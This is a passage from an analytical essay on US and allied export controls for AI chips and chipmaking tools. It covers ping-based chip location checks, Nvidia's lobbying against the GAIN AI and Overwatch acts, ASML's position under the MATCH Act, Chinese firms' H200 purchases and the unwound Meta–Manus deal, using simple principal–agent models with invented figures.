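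The department could choose among several methods, including on-site audits, company statements and ping-based location checks. In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within five milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 750 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, since ordinary network delays could cause it.

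The methods differ a lot in how much they would raise d. A statement from the buyer adds little if the buyer is diverting the chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits when only random or very sudden ones would work, and that a year is too long to wait. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, is right that visits announced in advance detect less, but the department could still use its discretion to make surprise visits.

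Nvidia has its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The software can also indicate which country a chip is in, and Huang now describes it as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026, three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced wider export-control programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Nvidia will require certain overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

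A company's tracking of its own chips raises the government's chance of detecting diversion only if the company reports what it finds, which Huang has promised to do. Nvidia has also appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and created the new board committee on national security and export controls. The committee could help with the problem raised by the Super Micro case, because staff could warn it when a senior executive wants a sale. But its members are Nvidia directors, who owe their duty to the company. They have good reason to protect it from penalties, but less reason to refuse a profitable sale that would probably never be penalized.

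None of the methods for locating a chip can identify who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia that passes every location check. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes such rentals because they were mostly legal, and the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres addresses them separately.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives governments another reason to track chips. If they ever want to restrain dangerous AI development by agreement, each will have to show its rivals that it has no large hidden stock of compute. Smuggled chips make such an agreement harder to verify because they may leave no formal records. Barnett also thinks widespread proliferation of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible. On this view, a smuggled chip does more harm than a licensed one with the same performance.

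### The objections to tracking

The cost of tracking is probably a weak objection to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tracking costs $100 per exported chip and that a diverted chip adds $15,000 to the rival's capability. At ψ = 2, each diversion does the home state $30,000 of harm, so tracking pays for itself if it prevents one diversion per 300 exported chips. A system that often raised false alarms would be more expensive, because honest customers might have to stop work during investigations.

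Privacy is a stronger objection to some kinds of tracking than to others. Software that monitors performance can reveal how busy a data centre is, which a cloud company may not want its supplier to know. A ping check needs only the chip's identity and how long the chip took to reply.

The most serious objection is that foreign customers may not trust the chips. Huang told the senators that some customers or countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, and the firm answered that its chips had no back doors or "kill switches" and shouldn't have any. A location check can't turn a chip off, but a foreign government may find that hard to confirm, especially after Washington's order in June 2026 cut allies off from Anthropic's models. If buyers turn to Chinese chips instead, r falls. Huawei has few chips to offer them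 for now, so this shift is likely to come later.

### Did Nvidia oppose tracking?

The public evidence is indirect. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

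Both statements could be honest. An association speaks for all its members, some of which may find tracking harder than Nvidia does, and a firm can think a requirement is feasible without wanting it. Foster didn't ask why Nvidia hadn't adopted such tools voluntarily, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

The checking condition suggests some reasons why Nvidia might resist tracking. Tracking raises d, so a firm that goes on selling as before should expect to pay more in penalties. It also gives the firm information that makes it harder to claim ignorance. And if only Nvidia tracked its chips, customers who disliked tracking could switch to AMD. These reasons apply even if Nvidia does not want its chips in China, as long as it cares more about its costs than about the harm that diverted chips do to the United States.

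The timing fits this explanation fairly well. Nvidia announced that it would make overseas cloud companies verify their chips' locations only after the Megaspeed scandal had brought a congressional investigation. By then, weak checks had become much riskier for the company. Fleet Intelligence came almost a year earlier, so Nvidia had started work on the technology before the pressure peaked. But at that stage it told Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, and declined to say whether it could prevent smuggling.

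## Lobbying and the government's own aims

In the principal–agent model, the government knows what it wants and looks for terms that will get a firm to do it. But Nvidia spends money and its executives' time on changing what the government wants. This makes it hard to infer the government's aims from its policies. Officials who approve a chip sale may have a low rivalry weight, or they may have a high one and have heard mostly from the seller.

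### Money, information and access

Officials who follow the state's rule approve a sale if s·m + r exceeds ψ·k. A firm can influence that decision through money, information and access.

Money gives a politician a reason outside the rule to approve, such as help with the next election. American companies can't donate directly to candidates for federal office, but they can set up a political action committee, a fund that passes on donations from people such as their employees. Nvidia formed one in August 2026, according to *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* (Lee, 2026).

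Information changes officials' estimates of r and k. If Nvidia can show that a Chinese buyer can get a nearly equal chip at home, officials should lower their estimate of k, which will improve their decision.

Access means time with decision-makers, which affects what arguments they hear and whether anyone is present to answer them. A firm that can reach the President may also get him to decide a question that licensing staff would otherwise have settled.

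One lobbyist can supply all three. Nvidia paid an outside firm, BGR Government Affairs, $120,000 for the last quarter of 2025, according to the firm's official filing (2026). Of the five lobbyists in the filing, one had handled relations with Congress for the White House and the National Security Council. Two had worked for Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the committee that writes the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Lobbyists with this experience know how a bill moves through Congress and whom to call about it.

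### When lobbying pays

Let V be the profit that a firm would gain from a favourable decision, Δp the amount by which lobbying raises the chance of that decision, and L the cost of the lobbying. A profit-maximizing firm lobbies if

V × Δp > L

Suppose the decision is worth $10 billion to the firm (an invented figure) and the lobbying costs $10.5 million. The lobbying pays for itself if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.105 percentage points, or about one in a thousand.

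The condition doesn't include the state's loss. In the worked example, the firm made $20,000 on each chip and a state with ψ = 2 lost $8,000, so 500,000 chips would earn the firm $10 billion and cost the state $4 billion. If lobbying raised the chance of approval by ten points, the firm would gain $1 billion in expectation and the state would lose $400 million.

Few people have a reason to lobby against such a sale, because a $4 billion loss spread over 340 million Americans is only about $12 each. The strongest opposition is therefore likely to come from other companies that would profit from a ban, and from politicians who care about the issue or can win votes with it.

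A firm may also leave lobbying to its competitors. If AMD stood to gain $1 billion from the same decision, spending $10.5 million alone would be justified only if it raised the chance of a favorable decision by more than one percentage point. AMD could instead save the money and still benefit if Nvidia's lobbying succeeded. Trade associations reduce this problem by sharing the cost among their members.

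### What the firms spend

Companies that lobby the US government have to disclose what they spend. These are totals for 2025:

| Organisation | Federal lobbying, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million |
| Amazon | $17.89 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $13.10 million |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million |
| Nvidia | $4.97 million |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | $1.82 million |

The figures for the four largest spenders come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which also notes that Nvidia's budget had grown sevenfold in a year. Nvidia's total equaled about twelve minutes of its revenue. The other two figures come from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government.

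CBS News reported on 1 December 2026, in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, that the campaign to preserve sales to China cost nearly $10.5 million. It said Timothy Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run the campaign and direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. The association can't have spent most of that money in 2025, because its whole budget for the year was $1.82 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found that Nvidia's and the association's reports for 2025 accounted for all but about $3.7 million of the CBS total. CBS may also have counted part of 2026. The two organisations spent another $1.74 million in the first quarter of 2026, and a second quarter at that rate would bring the total to about $10.3 million.

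NVIDIA (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, not all of it on China. Its filing named the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, but it also listed energy, quantum computing and workforce development. The form doesn't require a company to state whether it supports or opposes a bill.

However, these totals leave out some of the most valuable lobbying. Turner (2026), in *Brian Mast*, cites three sources who said Teter spoke to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. The same article counts 34 Nvidia lobbyists, up from 4 in 2022. Nvidia's filing names only five, so the 34 presumably include people at outside firms. An hour the chief executive spends with the President may be more valuable than the work of all these lobbyists, but it adds little or nothing to the reported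 total.

This may also explain why Nvidia spends so little on lobbying when it has so much at stake. If another $10 million of lobbying could buy even one more percentage point of a $10 billion prize, the company ought to spend it. It doesn't, which suggests that extra lobbyists add very little once a firm has policymakers' attention.

### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 some members of Congress tried to use the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, to restrict chip exports. Their GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. Supporters argued that this requirement would relieve domestic shortages, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025).

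The act targeted chip sales to China that displace sales to American buyers. A state might want to stop foreign sales that displace domestic ones even if it had no rival. Because chips were so scarce, giving Americans a right of first refusal might have left almost none for China.

Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported on 3 December 2025 that congressional leaders had left the act out. That same day, according to Fortune (2025), Jensen Huang met separately with President Trump and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Five days later, the President announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

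Nvidia's lobbying may have killed the act, but the White House also wanted it removed. The President was about to allow H200 sales, so he had his own reason to oppose a law that could block them, whether or not Huang had persuaded him to allow the sales.

Nvidia's victory was also incomplete, because the licensing rule of January 2026 has much the same aim as the act. The rule is weaker, since exporters only have to certify that American customers won't wait longer. Officials can also change its terms, whereas the act would have put the requirement into law.

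### A dinner and two reversals

The timing of a meeting can be misleading, as the case of Nvidia's H20 chip shows. In early April 2025, when the chip industry expected new curbs on the H20, Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. Within about a week the administration had backed off, according to *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025).

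Later that month the government stopped H20 sales after all. In July it reversed course again, and S&P Global reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, wrote to Lutnick to object. The dinner therefore seemed to have worked on 9 April but to have failed by the end of the month. The July reversal could mean that Nvidia's campaign succeeded, but the government may also have been using the chips as a bargaining counter in its trade talks with China.

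The Information's report on the licensing office raises the same difficulty. If Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to clear H200 exports faster, he may have been responding to Nvidia or carrying out a decision the President had announced in public, and staff would have felt the same pressure either way.

The government also influences the firm. According to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026), when Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in November 2026, it said that input from the US government had left it confident that he posed no national security risk. This gives Huang another reason to keep the President happy. An administration that has vouched for a chief executive may also find it awkward to conclude later that his company's checks on its customers were careless.

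### Firms that want different rules

Other AI firms have lobbied for rules that the chipmaker Nvidia opposes. According to press reports in November 2025, Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act openly and Amazon supported it privately. Both rent out computing power and buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, so a rule that put American buyers first would have helped them get more.

| Firms | Position | Effect on their business |
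|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | Against new limits on chip sales, at least until late 2026 | Keeps a large market open |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Reportedly for the GAIN AI Act | More chips for their data centres |
| Anthropic | For tighter chip controls | Fewer chips for Chinese competitors |
| Meta | For chip controls, but for fewer limits on open models | Holds back competitors and leaves Meta free to publish |

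Every position in the table suits the firm that holds it. This doesn't show that any firm is insincere, but it means officials can't learn much from counting the firms on each side. A rule that helps five buyers and hurts two sellers will have more supporters than opponents even if it does nothing for national security.

Competing lobbyists correct one another to some extent. When Nvidia claims that a sale won't delay American orders, Microsoft can check this against its own deliveries. But this works only when a well-funded company gains from the truth. No large American customer has an obvious commercial reason to investigate whether the Chinese army uses Nvidia's H20 chips.

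The model developers are catching up in lobbying spending. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than Nvidia, and OpenAI spent about $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Chip exports are only one of their concerns, and their interests differ from each other's. If two sides spend similar sums and their lobbying cancels out, Δp is close to zero for both. But neither can safely stop, because the other's lobbying would then take effect.

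### A government with several aims

The US government is divided too. The White House backed H200 sales and opposed the GAIN AI Act. The Commerce Department licensed sales to two firms that the Department of War lists as Chinese military companies. In Congress, members of both parties are pushing for tighter controls. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, leads on the AI Overwatch Act, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports it.

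To see why this matters to a lobbyist, suppose three offices assess the sale in the worked example. They all count the whole margin and agree on the facts, but they have different rivalry weights.

| Office | ψ | Payoff from the sale | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | $14,500 | Approve |
| B | 1 | $7,000 | Approve |
| C | 2 | −$8,000 | Refuse |

When most offices favour a sale but one opposes it, the sale fails if any office can block the licence and goes ahead if a majority decides. The firm can therefore win without changing anyone's mind, by getting the decision moved from a system where the opposing office has a veto to one where it can be outvoted or where an office that favours the sale decides alone. Access to the President is so valuable partly because he can settle disputes between departments.

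Nvidia's filing gives some idea of where it looks for support. On trade and export controls, the company reported contacting both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Council and two White House offices that deal with economics and science. It listed the defence department only under a separate heading, for chip design and AI, and named no specific bill there. This may reflect who was writing the rules at the time, but it would also fit a firm that focuses on officials who care about revenue as well as security.

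### The AI Overwatch Act

Supporters of tighter controls tried again in 2026. In July, Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Senate's version also included two related bills, the Chip Security Act on tracking chips and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

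The Overwatch Act has three main parts, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

- It bans sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell family to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- It gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- It restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

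The administration doesn't currently allow Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would mainly stop it from changing its mind, which it has done often. The 30-day review would give Congress a part in decisions that the President and the Commerce Department now make without it. How much influence Congress would gain depends on the procedure. If it has to pass a resolution that the President can veto, as it does to stop an arms sale, it would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by passing such a resolution.

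Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften these provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Opposition continued in November, when Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave chip controls out of the bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

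They seem to have lost, because on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, agreed to attach all three bills. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of 4 December, Congress hadn't passed the combined bill or released its final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, though the text could still change. The President could also veto the bill, but that would be a drastic way to protect Blackwell sales that his administration forbids.

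Huang now says he supports the Overwatch Act. Shortly after Scott's decision, Banks told Huang at the Senate hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" That figure matches Nvidia's total lobbying budget for 2025, so the company must have spent less than that on the bill. The question was still fair, because Huang had told House investigators that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America, which is hard to reconcile with support for a law that forbids it.

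The lobbying condition may explain Huang's support for the act. Suppose Blackwell sales to China would earn Nvidia $10 billion over the 18 months, but there is only a 10% chance that the administration would ever allow them. Defeating the ban is then worth $1 billion, and a $10.5 million campaign pays only if it raises the chance of defeat by more than 1.05 percentage points. (These figures are invented, apart from the cost of the campaign.) An increase that large might have been realistic in September, but it probably wasn't by December, when the leaders of both houses were in agreement. Nvidia had also stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) shows that it expected $130 billion of revenue in the next quarter without any Chinese data-centre chips. Huang had little to lose by supporting the act and might gain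 some goodwill.

Huang's support gained him little at the hearing. According to Hendrix's transcript, Scott asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", and told Huang that he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records. Huang's support would have been better evidence that he had changed his mind if he had given it in the summer, when opposition still had a chance.

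### Influence or agreement

A reasonable defence of lobbying is that it informs officials. Those who write rules about chips need to know how the chips work, what factories can produce and what foreign competitors sell, and the companies often know best. The first American chip rule had a loophole involving link speed, which Nvidia's engineers found within weeks. Consulting industry before writing a rule may help officials avoid such mistakes. If officials overestimate k, a firm that corrects them helps the state as well as itself.

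The defence that lobbying informs officials is strongest when they can check what they hear. Suppose everyone knows that Nvidia has records showing whether American orders are late. It will produce them if they help its case, so officials should take a refusal as a bad sign. Officials have no such check on claims about China's industry in ten years' time, or on statements made in private meetings, where nobody from the other side can object. Warren complained in a Senate Banking Committee statement that Huang had found time for a private dinner with Republican senators after declining to testify in public. Her account is partisan, and Huang did testify later, but the complaint is relevant to whether lobbying informs anyone.

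Trade associations are a further problem because it's unclear whose knowledge they pass on. Turner quotes a former official of the Semiconductor Industry Association who said that Nvidia's Teter had co-opted the group to oppose stricter controls. Nvidia's policy is that sitting on an association's board doesn't mean it agrees with the association's positions. If the former official is right, Congress heard Nvidia's view from both the company and the association, and may have counted it as two opinions. The former official may, however, resent having lost an internal argument.

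Policy outcomes are unlikely to show how much influence Nvidia has. With $10 billion at stake, its $10.5 million of lobbying pays for itself if it raises the chance of a favourable decision by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to detect. Even a ten-point increase, which would repay the spending nearly a hundred times over, wouldn't be detectable in the half-dozen major decisions on chip exports since 2025. Nvidia lost several of those decisions, including the B30A and the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres, so it doesn't control the government, but it may still have made each favourable decision more likely.

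Documents would be better evidence of why officials approved the sale. If officials wrote down a high estimate of the military risk, met Nvidia, and then approved the sale without revising the estimate or finding a new benefit, something other than information changed the decision. If they revised the estimate because of Nvidia data that outside experts could confirm, the company had informed them. If a rule repeated the company's text, that would show some kind of influence, though the text might have improved the rule. Comparing Nvidia with a chipmaker that had an equally good case but no access to the President would also help.

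Some of this evidence may become public. In November 2026, the senior Democrats on two congressional tax committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. The most useful evidence would be the licensing staff's own assessments of the H200, dated before and after the President's announcement.

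## Dutch, Japanese and Chinese firms and their governments

Both Washington and Beijing can block Nvidia's chip sales to China, one through export controls and the other by refusing imports. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the circuits on the most advanced chips, has to satisfy a third government as well. Its home state, the Netherlands, licenses its exports, but the United States also wants to influence what it sells to China.

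### One firm, several governments

A firm in this position is an example of *common agency*, in which one agent answers to several principals. With two governments, the firm chooses the action a that gives it the highest value of

m(a) − t₁(a) − t₂(a)

Here m(a) is the firm's profit before any government steps in, and t₁ and t₂ are what it expects each government to make it pay, with a reward counted as a negative payment. The firm responds only to the total, so each government's terms can undo the other's.

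Suppose, using invented figures, that a toolmaker earns $5 million a year by servicing machines in China. If Washington fines it $8 million for doing so, it stops. But if Beijing responds by cutting the firm's other profits by $6 million when it stops, the firm loses $3 million by servicing the machines and $6 million by stopping, so it carries on. Washington now needs a fine of more than $11 million to make it stop, when $8 million was enough before. The firm loses money either way, and if both governments keep increasing their penalties, it may do best to leave one of the two countries altogether.

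When governments only permit or forbid a sale, the firm follows the strictest government. For example, a Dutch export licence allows ASML to sell but doesn't pay it to, so an American ban with a large enough penalty stops the sale despite the licence.

In *Common Agency* (1986), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set out the general theory for principals who can't observe what the agent does and who set their terms separately. They found that the combined terms still induce the agent's action at the lowest possible cost, but that the action is usually not the best one for the principals as a group. Governments could therefore often do better by agreeing on terms beforehand, even if they wanted somewhat different things.

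### ASML between The Hague and Washington

The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. The dispute is about its next-best machines, called *immersion DUV*, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water to print finer lines. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales this year, according to ifeng's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

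American pressure on the Dutch government dates back to at least April 2024, when the Biden administration was reportedly urging it to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before Dutch controls took effect that January (Fortune, 2024). In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to two ASML tools that the United States had been regulating unilaterally. ASML expected no effect on its earnings, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024). The restrictions stayed roughly the same, but Dutch officials now issued the licences, which matters to a government that expects to disagree with Washington about the next tool.

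By April 2026, ASML needed a licence to ship its more advanced immersion machines to certain Chinese companies but could still supply other parts of the Chinese market (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). The MATCH Act, one of the three bills American senators want to attach to the annual defence bill, would restrict most of those remaining sales.

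The bill has changed several times. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), gave allies 150 days to adopt controls like America's, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they didn't, the United States would claim jurisdiction over their equipment, even if it contained only a trace of controlled American content. An ally that aligned later could have the American controls lifted, but it would then be running much the same policy itself.

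A revised version in mid-April kept the ban on ASML's immersion machines but softened the rule on servicing. Freifeld reported for Reuters that firms would still need a licence to service machines in restricted Chinese factories, but officials would no longer have to refuse it. A third text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would have set the deadline at 240 days instead of 150. In late November, the press still reported a deadline of 150 days.

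A deadline also gives Chinese factories a reason to stock up beforehand. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) puts ASML's third-quarter sales at €11.7 billion. If a fifth of that came from China, ASML would sell Chinese customers about €3.8 billion worth of equipment and services in 150 days, or €6.2 billion in 240, even if they didn't stock up.

### Why the two governments disagree

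The Dutch government has taken ASML's side. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). People's Daily is a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute, but Dutch ministers have said similar things at home. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the United States shouldn't set export policy for Dutch companies, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

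The Netherlands may worry less about China than the United States does, but under the state's rule from earlier (approve if s·m + r exceeds ψ·k), the two governments could disagree even if they were equally worried. Suppose a machine has a margin of $20 million and adds $15 million to China's capability, and both governments have a rivalry weight of 0.5. The Netherlands counts the margin and $2 million of benefit to its own capability, so the sale is worth $14.5 million to it. The United States counts neither and loses $7.5 million. They reach opposite decisions because only the Netherlands shares in the profit.

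Some of ASML's shareholders and suppliers are American, so the real American s isn't quite zero. Still, a state should be more willing to ban other countries' profitable exports than its own. The April revision fits this prediction. It removed countrywide curbs on a type of etching tool made by California's Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron, but kept the ban on immersion lithography machines, which no American company makes. However, lithography is also harder for China to replace than etching, so a government concerned only with security might have made the same choice.

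The bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, that is most of what it sells in China in a year. But customers elsewhere want more machines than ASML can make, and it plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027. If it can move staff and parts from Chinese orders to other orders, it will lose less than $9 billion. It probably can't move all of them, because much of the demand from AI is for extreme ultraviolet machines rather than the older kind.

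ASML argues that a ban would speed up the progress of China's own toolmakers. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also thinks that Chinese lithography companies have made little progress and lack motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The two claims are compatible if Chinese toolmakers lack motivation because their customers can still buy from ASML. Nvidia makes the same dependence argument for its chips, and the argument has the same weakness in both cases, since Beijing was already trying to replace foreign machines. The argument may still be stronger for lithography, because a Chinese factory that can buy a working Dutch machine has little reason to use a worse one while its maker learns.

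In early December the bill's prospects were uncertain. Senator Tim Scott had agreed to attach it to the defence bill, but Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, called it too broad and said it might slip to 2027. Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington to argue against it, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). A home state was thus lobbying a foreign legislature on behalf of its firm. The principal–agent model with a single government leaves out this kind of influence.

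### Tokyo Electron

Tokyo Electron is Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment. Its etching tools compete directly with those of the American firm Lam Research, which gives Washington a commercial reason to restrict it that doesn't apply to ASML's immersion machines. American, Dutch and Japanese rules cover different tools, customers and repairs, and American suppliers generally face the strictest ones. As TrendForce points out, Chinese factories can therefore buy from whichever country is most lenient.

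Suppose Lam and Tokyo Electron can each supply the same Chinese factory at a profit of $10 million, and the tool adds $15 million to China's capability. If Washington alone forbids the sale, Lam loses $10 million, Tokyo Electron gains it, and China still gets the tool. If both governments forbid it, both firms give up the chance of the order, but China goes without the tool, so a ban by both countries is worth much more than twice a ban by one.

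Tokyo is in the reverse position. Even a Japanese government that fears China would rather not act first, because Lam would take the orders Japanese firms gave up if American rules later loosened. CNAS (2026) describes this as a coordination problem, in which no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. A common deadline helps, provided the allies believe Washington will also bind its own firms. The softer servicing rule should make the bill more acceptable to ASML and Tokyo Electron, according to Tom's Hardware, although American officials could still refuse a licence for any particular repair.

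### How a dominant state steers foreign firms

The United States can threaten to withhold things that ASML needs, though it can't tax the firm's Chinese profits or appoint its managers. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023), by Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models this kind of power. In the model, a dominant state, or *hegemon*, is part of a network of firms that buy from and sell to one another. It asks a foreign firm to do something costly, such as give up a customer, and threatens to cut the firm off if it refuses. The firm complies as long as complying costs it less than being cut off would.

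Much of the hegemon's power comes from combining threats. In a hypothetical case, compliance would cost a toolmaker $3 billion, while losing its American components or its American customers would cost it $2 billion each. Neither threat alone is enough to make the firm comply, but if refusal would bring both losses, the firm would lose $4 billion, so it complies. A government can combine such threats more easily than the separate companies that supply the parts and buy the machines.

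ASML's position is probably worse than the toolmaker's. It makes light sources in San Diego for its machines, and without them it would lose far more than its Chinese sales. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists penalties Washington could in theory impose on ASML or Tokyo Electron, including fines, the seizure of assets and the loss of American technology.

The hegemon can demand only so much, because the firm can refuse. In the example, the toolmaker would refuse a demand that cost it $5 billion. A threat also works only if the firm believes it. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips on ASML's machines, so cutting ASML off for long would damage the American AI industry. The threat of a fine is more believable, because a fine would hurt the United States much less.

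Threats also lead other countries to protect themselves. In a later paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger show that countries may give up some gains from trade to depend less on a hegemon, and that they do this too much when each acts alone. ASML could try to replace its American parts, though that would take years. The Dutch government is working with Germany, France and the European Commission on its response to the bill. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the bill's plan to align allies' controls "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

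China can make threats too, since it is a large customer and a supplier of materials. When two dominant states make opposite demands of one firm, the firm loses money whichever state it obeys, as in the common-agency example.

### Chinese companies that want American chips

For Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the home state is China and the rival state is the United States. These firms disagree with Beijing over what they buy rather than what they sell. They want the best chips they can get, while Beijing wants them to use Chinese ones so that the domestic chip industry has customers.

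Suppose, using invented figures, that an H200 would earn Alibaba $10,000 more than a Huawei chip would. The H200 would also add $5,000 to China's capability now, but the lost order would set Huawei back by $20,000. For Beijing, r is therefore −$15,000. Adding Alibaba's $10,000 makes the purchase worth −$5,000, even before Beijing counts any gain to America. If Huawei has already sold everything it can make, the import takes no order from it, so r is $5,000 and the purchase is worth $15,000, less whatever Beijing subtracts for America's gain. Beijing should therefore refuse imports when Huawei has chips to spare and allow them when Huawei doesn't, unless Beijing minds America's gain a great deal.

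Beijing told companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips in September 2025, then approved H200 purchases in January 2026, but months passed without a delivery. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that analysts thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

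ByteDance and Tencent each received a first shipment of 10,000 H200s in August, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). That was about a tenth of the American allowance, which James puts at up to 100,000 chips per company. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

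The example can't explain why Beijing kept the numbers so low during a shortage. The reason may be that engineers who get an H200 keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei's later. This is true even if Huawei had no chips to sell them at the time. A small quota relieves the shortage where it is worst and leaves most engineers with a reason to learn Huawei's system. Beijing may also have held back approvals to gain leverage in negotiations with Washington.

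### Manus

The Manus case tested whether a Chinese AI company could leave its home state. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, in March 2025. After the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. The move also let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). On 29 December 2025 Meta bought the company for about $2 billion.

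Beijing reviewed the sale and blocked it in spring 2026 on national security grounds. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the completed purchase. By June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the purchase (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). The founders are back in control, though it was still unclear in September who would own the company. Tencent might become its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

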